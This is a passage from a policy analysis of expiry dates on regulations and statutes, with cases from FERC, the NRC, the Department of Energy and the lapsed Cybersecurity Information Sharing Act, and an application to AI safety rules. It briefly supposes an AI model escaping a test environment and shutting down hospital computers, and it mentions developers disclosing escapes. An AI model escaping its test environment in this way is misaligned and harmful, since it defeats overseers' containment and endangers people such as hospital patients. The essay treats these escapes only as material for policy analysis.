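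The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received eleven comments on the companion proposal and judged some of those about aircraft to be significant and adverse. It withdrew the aircraft rule's expiry date two days before it was due to take effect, according to the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that three months later, in April, the NRC issued a new final rule that answered some of the objections and set the expiry for 8 April 2027. The NRC must invite comments on costs and benefits before then.

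#### The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy tried to include much more. In May 2026 it proposed expiry dates for 28 "parts" (chapters) of the Code. Twenty-one would have expired after one year, including rules on research grants and guidelines for choosing a nuclear waste site. The other seven, which mostly protect classified information and nuclear facilities, would have expired after five.

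The department still left some of its most important rules off the list. It omitted nuclear safety rules because they support a scheme that protects contractors and the public financially after a nuclear accident, and it feared that even the possibility of expiry would make it harder to hire contractors. It also omitted the efficiency standards for household appliances, although the order named a statute they are based on.

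In *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026), the attorneys general of 14 states counted more than 500 regulations in the 28 parts and objected that the department had not explained what any of them did or what would happen without them. They could not tell, for instance, whether existing research grants would continue. They also pointed out that the White House's regulatory office had classed the sunset rule as significant, which seemed inconsistent with the department's use of a procedure for uncontroversial changes. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project and several consumer and environmental groups also objected that the department had offered no legal or factual analysis.

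The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that the identical proposal is still pending and that the department has given no date for a decision. The department could adopt the same expiry dates later, this time after answering the comments.

### Is automatic repeal legal?

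US agencies normally have to use the same procedure to repeal a rule as to create one, and they have to give reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The attorneys general cite that case against the Department of Energy. They argue that if a regulation ends because a date has passed, the agency has never given a reason for ending that particular regulation.

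Defenders can reply that the agency adopted the expiry date by rulemaking. It published the date, took comments and gave its reasons, so when the date arrives it is only carrying out a decision it has already made. The Department of Energy adds that an expiry date does not force any regulation to end, because the department will decide later whether to extend the regulation.

These two replies don't fit together well. If the agency makes its decision in the sunset rule, it should explain there why each regulation ought to end, and if the decision is meant to come later, simply letting the date pass doesn't count as making it. The attorneys general call the result a "regulatory repeal with a delayed effective date", which seems a fair description for a list of 500 unexplained regulations. The department promised to ask for comments before any regulation expired, but its text made expiry automatic,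 and one commenter objected that a regulation could expire even if the department never asked.

The department also argued that the president's order was enough justification by itself. The attorneys general responded by citing a 2025 decision by a federal district court in Washington, which held that carrying out a presidential directive does not amount to reasoned decision-making.

FERC and the NRC face less legal risk because they gave a reason for each regulation. A one-sentence explanation is enough when Congress has repealed the statute. For a regulation that still protects people, an agency would need evidence that the protection was no longer worth its cost. An agency with that evidence could repeal the regulation directly and would not need an expiry date. The legal risk therefore encourages agencies to put expiry dates on regulations that are no longer useful.

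Brookings raises a separate problem with adding expiry dates to existing regulations. Agencies wrote those regulations on the assumption that they would last, and companies may have invested on that basis. Under Supreme Court precedent, an agency that changes its policy must take such reliance into account. An expiry date in a new rule is easier to defend, because the agency can justify it along with the rest of the rule and companies know about it before they invest.

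Brookings also suggests that agencies protect new rules by stating that they do not intend the rules to expire automatically, even if costs and benefits differ from the forecast. A later administration could still add an expiry date, but it would have to explain why it disagreed. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments in a case about mass expiry, because the health department and the Department of Energy both withdrew their rules first.

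### Does expiry lead to evaluation?

Supporters of expiry dates expect agencies to evaluate their rules, while sceptics expect them to renew the important ones in bulk and give up a few trivial ones. FERC and the NRC did give up trivial rules. They set no expiry dates for the important ones, which takes even less work than renewing them, so they have not yet needed to renew any.

The Department of Energy's withdrawn rule is the closest example of a mass renewal. The order set a one-year limit for existing regulations. Before the public had commented, the department stated in a single paragraph that an extension was warranted for all seven of its security-related parts and gave them five years. The decision may well have been right, since few people would want rules on access to nuclear material to lapse. But if one paragraph can justify extending seven parts at once, an agency can meet its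 deadlines without evaluating the rules.

In another example, Idaho's legislature adjourned in 2019 without passing the usual yearly bill to keep the state's agency rules in force, so the entire code was about to expire. The governor's administration readopted most of the rules within weeks and let others lapse. The Department of Energy cites the state's figure of more than 19,000 restrictions rescinded that year, but nobody could have studied the effects of a whole state's rules in a few weeks. The department also mentions New Jersey and Indiana, where agency rules expire after seven years unless renewed, but gives no evidence that expiry led either state to study its rules more carefully.

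One argument for expiry dates is that the order made FERC and the NRC search their rulebooks, and they found provisions that should have been removed long ago. Congress repealed most of a law on power plant fuel in 1987, but a FERC regulation under that law was still in the Code of Federal Regulations 38 years later. Removing such provisions takes little work and saves lawyers some time.

The expiry date may have contributed little to this. FERC had already concluded that the 53 regulations were unnecessary, and it could have used the same direct final procedure to repeal them immediately. The expiry date kept them in force for an extra year. That year would be useful if someone discovered a need for one of them, but people could already object during the comment period, and the one serious objection arrived then.

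The aircraft rule is the best test so far, because it is the only one on the FERC and NRC lists that clearly addresses a serious danger. The NRC has already had to answer criticism of its reasoning once. If it publishes a careful study before April 2027 of what the assessments have revealed and whether designers changed their reactors as a result, that will be evidence that expiry dates can lead agencies to evaluate their rules. If it repeats its 2025 argument and lets the rule expire, it will have used the expiry date to slowly repeal a rule it had already decided to drop.

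### A small AI regulator with a few important rules

An AI safety agency would have no obsolete rules that it could let expire. Suppose it has six rules, covering incident reports, safety tests, security, safety frameworks, access for outside testers, and protection for whistleblowers. If it could exempt any rule necessary for public safety, as the NRC did, it might exempt all six, and the expiry dates would have no effect. Without exemptions, it would lose a rule it still needed each time it missed a renewal deadline.

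The agency would also struggle to review its rules before they expired. In the earlier example, an AI regulator had eight experts, and a proper review took two of them a year. If six rules expired in the same year, the agency could review at most four, even if its experts did nothing else. If the dates were spread over five years, the six reviews would take 30% of the experts' time (12 of 40 expert-years). That is possible, but it is a lot of time for an agency that also has to investigate incidents. With any less time, it would probably renew some rules with a single paragraph, as the Department of Energy did.

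The risk of an accidental lapse also adds up across renewals. Six rules that each need renewal every five years require 12 renewals in a decade. If the agency had a 2% chance of missing each deadline, because of a vacancy at the top, a government shutdown or a clerical error, it would have about a 22% chance of losing at least one rule by accident (1 − 0.98^12). The 2% is invented, but FERC's misplaced date shows that such mistakes happen. Losing a rule on paper maps would hardly affect FERC, but an AI agency that lost its incident-reporting rule might not hear about the next escape from a test environment, and it would need months of rulemaking to restore the rule.

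Developers could also put off complying with a rule as its expiry date approaches. A company that expects a security rule to lapse in a year has less reason to spend $5 million to comply with it. The Department of Energy worried about a similar effect on its contractors, so it exempted its nuclear safety rules from expiry.

The costs of a safety rule are easier to count than its benefits, as the NRC found with its aircraft rule. This is a problem for expiry dates as well as for regulatory budgets, because if an AI agency has to prove that a rule is worth extending, the imbalance favours letting it lapse.

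Expiry dates still suit technical details in AI rules that go out of date quickly and do little harm if they lapse, such as the format of a report or a list of approved tests. For the few rules that matter most, an agency that wants the pressure of a deadline could write the date into each rule from the start, along with the figures it will collect, and give each rule a different year. It could also require a published evaluation and a signed decision before a rule is either renewed or allowed to expire, and keep the rule in force until both exist. This would prevent an accidental lapse and answer most of the legal objection. But it would also remove the threat of automatic expiry that was supposed to make the agency act, and officials could go back to missing deadlines unless outsiders could sue over a late decision, as they can under the Clean Air Act.

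## Expiry dates in statutes and the risk of losing a safety law

A US agency may need only one official's signature to extend a rule, but extending a federal statute takes a new law. Both houses of Congress have to pass it, and the president normally has to sign it. A renewal can fail at any of these steps, even if most legislators support the law.

As a law's expiry date approaches, the legislature can evaluate and improve the law, as supporters of sunset clauses hope. It can also renew the law unchanged, often by altering one date in a much larger bill. Some legislators may refuse to renew it until they get something else they want, and if the legislature doesn't reach a deal in time, the law lapses.

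### Sunset laws in the states and in Israel

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* reports that 35 state legislatures passed such laws in the late 1970s to review agencies that many people considered wasteful. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money. More than 20 states, including Texas, still hold some form of sunset review, and a few have revived theirs when budgets were tight.

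Romano, who favours sunset clauses, concludes from studies of the early reviews that the reviews were successful on balance. States closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. But she acknowledges that the studies are few and mostly qualitative. The results also don't show how much the expiry dates contributed, because a legislature can order an agency to improve without threatening to close it.

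*Sunset Legislation in the States*, a Mercatus Center study by Baugus and Bose, describes the usual sunset review. Every four to twelve years, legislative staff or state auditors collect data, interview an agency's managers and interested parties, and check its accounts. The legislature then renews the agency, renews it with changes, merges it with another or closes it. In several of the states examined, most agencies and statutes survived, many with changes.

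Baugus and Bose think legislatures use sunset reviews mainly to gain influence. Many state legislators work part-time and know much less about an agency than the governor's staff do. An agency that needs their votes to survive has a strong reason to listen to them. Legislators can use the threat of letting it expire to correct an agency that has drifted from its purpose, but also to get something unrelated to its performance.

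In 2017, Texas nearly lost the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, when the legislature ended its regular session without renewing it. The lieutenant governor had held up the renewal to force a special session on other subjects, including property taxes and which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the board.

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws studied had expired, which contradicts the common view that such laws usually become permanent. Bar-Siman-Tov also found that the Knesset's use of temporary laws differed greatly from the theory that they are experiments that lead to better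 regulation.

Neither record gives a good estimate of how often a legislature would lose a safety law it meant to keep. The American states mostly renewed, but they were largely reviewing permanent agencies, with employees and licence holders who would defend them. The Knesset mostly didn't renew, though some of the Israeli laws may have dealt with a temporary problem and expired as planned.

### The law that lapsed twice

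The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about computer attacks. A bank that discovers a website hackers are using against it, for example, can send the address to other banks and the government. Companies have to remove personal information before sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act shields such sharing from antitrust claims and other lawsuits, and exempts the information from disclosure laws. The act also limits how regulators can use what companies share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

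Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and by 2025 it had some evidence to review. Privacy had been one of the main worries in 2015, but the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no illegal sharing of personal information. Congress also had gaps to fix, because the act's definitions don't explicitly cover industrial control systems and the act doesn't mention AI.

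Congress had neither updated nor renewed the act when it expired on 30 September 2025. The table shows what has happened since. The lapse dates come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force, under the bill that ended a government shutdown |
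| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, under a spending bill |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force, under a stopgap funding bill |

#### What changed for companies

Companies could still share information during a lapse, but the act no longer protected new sharing. A company's lawyers had to decide whether another law would protect the company if a customer or competitor sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies in November to prepare for another lapse, which came eleven weeks later.

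The law firm article *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* says the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. If so, companies that kept sharing cyber threat information in October 2025 eventually regained their protection. But they could not have counted on that at the time, so a cautious company would have stopped sharing.

It is unclear how many companies actually stopped sharing information. Cybersecurity Dive reported in November 2025 that officials and executives feared the government was receiving less of it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Neither account includes figures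 for what companies shared before and during a lapse.

Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse covered the same six weeks as the government shutdown. Daniel adds that the cybersecurity agency has since sent fewer alerts, which he attributes to cuts to its staff and funding. An evaluator could look at what companies sent each other, which the shutdown should have affected less than what they sent the government.

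#### Why Congress did not renew it

The act had unusually broad support. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend the act to 2035. The main obstacle was Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act. Roll Call reports that Paul would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the act with the cybersecurity agency that has the same initials. Paul objects to that agency's past work on disinformation.

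Paul cancelled a committee meeting where Peters had expected a renewal to be taken up. Because the act had an expiry date, it then lapsed without Paul having to persuade a majority that it was bad.

In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of the bill includes one. Congress does not appear to have settled the matter by 5 December, six days before the act expires again.

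The expiry date has therefore led to more than a year of negotiation but no improvement to the act. Daniel suggests renewing it unchanged for a medium term, so that legislators have time to add definitions for AI, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

This is only one law, and the dispute over speech has little to do with how well it works. But it should have been fairly easy to renew, because it is voluntary and the companies it covers want it. An AI safety law that imposes duties on companies would probably have less support from business.

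### Romano and Coffee on laws passed after a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire. She argues that voters and the media demand action before anyone understands what went wrong. Legislators want to be re-elected, so they reach for proposals that advocates have already written, often to solve different problems. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. She says research gave little support to its corporate governance rules, such as the requirement for independent audit committees.

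Mistakes of this kind last because US statutes are hard to repeal. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an auditor vouch for their internal financial controls. Financial firms also change their behaviour in response to a law, so even a good rule may stop suiting the industry.

Romano would make such laws expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. By then people should know more about the crisis and about the law's effects. She doesn't think a date is enough by itself, because busy legislators could treat the review as a formality. She would add:

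- **Criteria in the statute.** For the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, reviewers might ask whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses paid more for credit.
- **A review panel**, which would recommend repealing, renewing or revising the law.
- **A timetable.** If the responsible committees did not act in time, the panel's recommendation would go to a vote of the full House and Senate automatically.

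The automatic vote could have helped the cybersecurity act by making it harder for a committee chairman to keep a renewal from the full Senate.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Columbia law professor John Coffee argues that a small, well-funded group with a lot at stake usually defeats a large, scattered one. Banks know what a rule costs them, while millions of savers hardly notice it. A crisis briefly reverses this by making the public angry enough for politicians to organise it. Once the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage and weakens the law through weak rules, weak enforcement and eventually amendments. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, an expiry date five years after a crisis would force a new vote at a time that suits the industry.

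Dodd-Frank fits the pattern fairly well. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, notes that regulators drafted the rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Congress also raised the size at which a bank faces strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high, so he accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes. But he argues that the industry will get them corrected without an expiry date, and may go too far.

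Romano replies that investors are not as helpless as Coffee suggests, because unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers regularly lobby on financial laws, and businesses often disagree with each other. She also finds Coffee inconsistent. If industry controls what happens after a crisis, she argues, the same process can't be trusted to fix a law's flaws. A sunset review in Congress would at least take place in public, whereas agencies can weaken a law through technical decisions that few people follow.

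The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because an industry that wants fewer rules will attack good and bad ones alike, so flaws can disappear along with useful protections. Romano's list of powerful investor groups also doesn't fully rebut Coffee's argument. Coffee argues that even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks on systemic risk (the danger that one bank's failure brings down others), because tighter rules can reduce lending and jobs.

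Romano's argument about timing is stronger, since eight years is a long wait for a fairly small correction. She is also right that permanence did not protect Dodd-Frank from being weakened. But its opponents had to win votes in Congress or persuade regulators. If the law had had an expiry date, they would only have had to block a renewal.

Both may also overstate the role of crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the idea that panic after a crisis is the main explanation for major financial laws.

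Coffee observed in 2018 that Europe had been slower both to pass financial reforms and to undo them, because no single party can dominate EU politics. The AI Act is a partial counterexample, since the EU delayed its high-risk duties before they took effect.

### An AI law passed after an incident

Suppose an AI model escapes from a test environment and shuts down the computers of several hospitals. Within four months, Congress requires developers to disconnect all test environments from the internet. Two years later, after developers have spent heavily to comply, investigators find that the model got out through a supplier's maintenance account, which the law doesn't cover.

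Romano's argument applies well here, because an expiry date would bring the law back to Congress after the investigators had reported, and Congress could replace the useless requirement. But Coffee would expect the hospitals to be out of the news by then. Developers could show exactly what the law costs them, while the people it might save from the next incident don't know they will be affected, so Congress might let the law expire without replacing it.

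Both could be right, because knowledge can improve while political support declines. A date six years after the incident would give evaluators more evidence than a date two years after it, but the public would be paying less attention by then. The investigation would also have to produce an answer before that date, and current state laws don't say what evidence developers must keep after an incident.

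AI differs from banking in two ways that affect Coffee's argument. Decades can pass between financial crashes, but several AI developers disclosed escapes in the summer of 2026. If such incidents continue, the public may stay interested. AI companies are also not united, since OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law. It might not support a law that restricted its own tests more than its competitors'.

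A safety law could lose support because it works. If the disconnection rule had prevented every escape for five years, its opponents could point out that nothing had happened and that the rule was expensive. Legislators would struggle to answer them, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence either way.

### When an expiry date pays

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the risk of a lapse. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI safety law will turn out not to be worth keeping, and that it would waste $250 million if it stayed in force. An expiry date saves that money. But if the law is good, there is a 10% chance that it lapses anyway, which causes a loss L. The expiry date breaks even when

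0.4 × 250 = 0.6 × 0.1 × L

Setting $100 million equal to 0.06 × L gives an L of about $1.7 billion. The expiry date is worth having only if a lapse would cost less than that.

This version makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the legislature always lets a bad law expire and never repeals one without an expiry date. It also assumes that the review is free. A more general formula is

L = (p × e × W − c) / ((1 − p) × m)

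where p is the chance that the law is bad, e is the chance that the expiry date gets rid of a bad law that would otherwise have stayed, W is the waste, c is the cost of the review and m is the chance that a good law lapses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even loss from a lapse |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.7 billion |
| The law has a 20% chance of being bad, not 40% | $625 million |
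| Expiry removes only half of bad laws | $833 million |
| The review costs $20 million | $1.3 billion |
| A good law has a 2% chance of lapsing | $8.3 billion |
| A good law has a 30% chance of lapsing | $556 million |
| Expiry removes only 10% of bad laws | $167 million |

In the last row, a bad law is no more likely to end than a good one, as would happen if survival depended on an unrelated dispute, such as one over speech on social media. The break-even loss then falls to a tenth of the original figure. Most of the value of an expiry date therefore comes from an evaluation that distinguishes good laws from bad ones and a legislature that acts on it.

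Short renewals add to the risk of losing a good law. The cybersecurity act will have reached four expiry dates in under 15 months. If a good law had a 10% chance of lapsing at each of four dates, it would have a 34% chance of lapsing at least once, and the break-even loss would be about $485 million.

L is harder to estimate because it depends on what the law prevents and how long the law lapses. If the law reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, it is worth $1 billion a year. A six-week lapse, like the cybersecurity act's first, would then cost about $115 million, and the expiry date would easily be worthwhile under the original assumptions. It would stop being worthwhile if the lapse lasted more than 20 months, or more than two months if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

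These figures assume that a law works as well after a lapse as it did before. But a safety office could lose its staff during a long lapse, and developers could dismantle systems they had built to comply. Some developers might stop investing in compliance well before the expiry date. If that cost the public $50 million each time a good law approached expiry, even when the legislature renewed it on time, the break-even loss would fall from $1.7 billion to about $1.2 billion.

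The calculation also leaves out any harm a bad law does beyond its cost. If a badly designed duty made developers hide incidents, the loss could be far more than $250 million, which would strengthen the case for an expiry date.

### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

SB 53 and the EU AI Act have review clauses but no general expiry date. Utah has adopted an expiry date, and some members of Congress have proposed one. The effect of expiry depends on whether the date applies to a protection for the public, an exemption for companies or a ban on state laws.

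| Law or proposal | What ends on the date | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Mainly a protection, with some exemptions | Companies lose a duty, but also a way to get relief from other rules |
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | A protection | Federal testing stops |
| SANDBOX Act | An exemption | Companies have to follow the waived rules again |
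| House draft of June 2026 | A ban on state laws | States get their powers back |

#### Protections

Utah's 2024 act requires some businesses to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. It also created an office that can temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI products. The act was originally due to expire in May 2025. That year the legislature moved the date to July 2027 and narrowed the duty to disclose. The original date came only a year after the act took effect, which was too soon to measure much. The legislature may have relied more on complaints and the office's experience than on evidence about consumers.

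In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and developers could not release a system without taking part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also require the department to use what it learns to propose a permanent system of oversight. This is close to Romano's design, because the programme would produce evidence for the renewal decision. But Congress could still fail to vote on a good proposal in time, and the testing would then stop.

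#### Exemptions

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and a company could ask for more time. When the waiver ran out, the company would have to follow the ordinary rules again. A missed deadline would therefore restore a protection, which makes it much less dangerous for the public than a missed deadline under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

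Companies without a waiver could also serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because the companies with the most to gain from a waiver would probably apply first.

If Coffee is right, exemptions will probably be renewed more often than protections. A company that has built a product around a waiver will fight to keep it, whereas few members of the public will know it exists. But this isn't certain. The cybersecurity act also gives companies a legal benefit, and 35 business groups could not get it renewed for long.

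#### Bans on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The House draft of June 2026 would have limited state AI laws for three years, and it has not become law either.

If a ban on state regulation is temporary, supporters of state regulation benefit from delay in Congress. They would not need a majority to end the ban in the third year, and a single committee chairman could help them by blocking its renewal. Companies that wanted one national standard would have to win a second vote to extend the ban or persuade Congress to pass that standard before the ban expired.

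A three-year ban could have lasting effects. If it covered laws such as SB 53, California might stop receiving incident reports, and its staff might move to other jobs. In the third year, Congress would have to decide whether states should regulate AI again, with three fewer years of evidence about what happens when they do. A ban that stopped states from enforcing their laws but let them keep collecting reports would avoid some of this loss.
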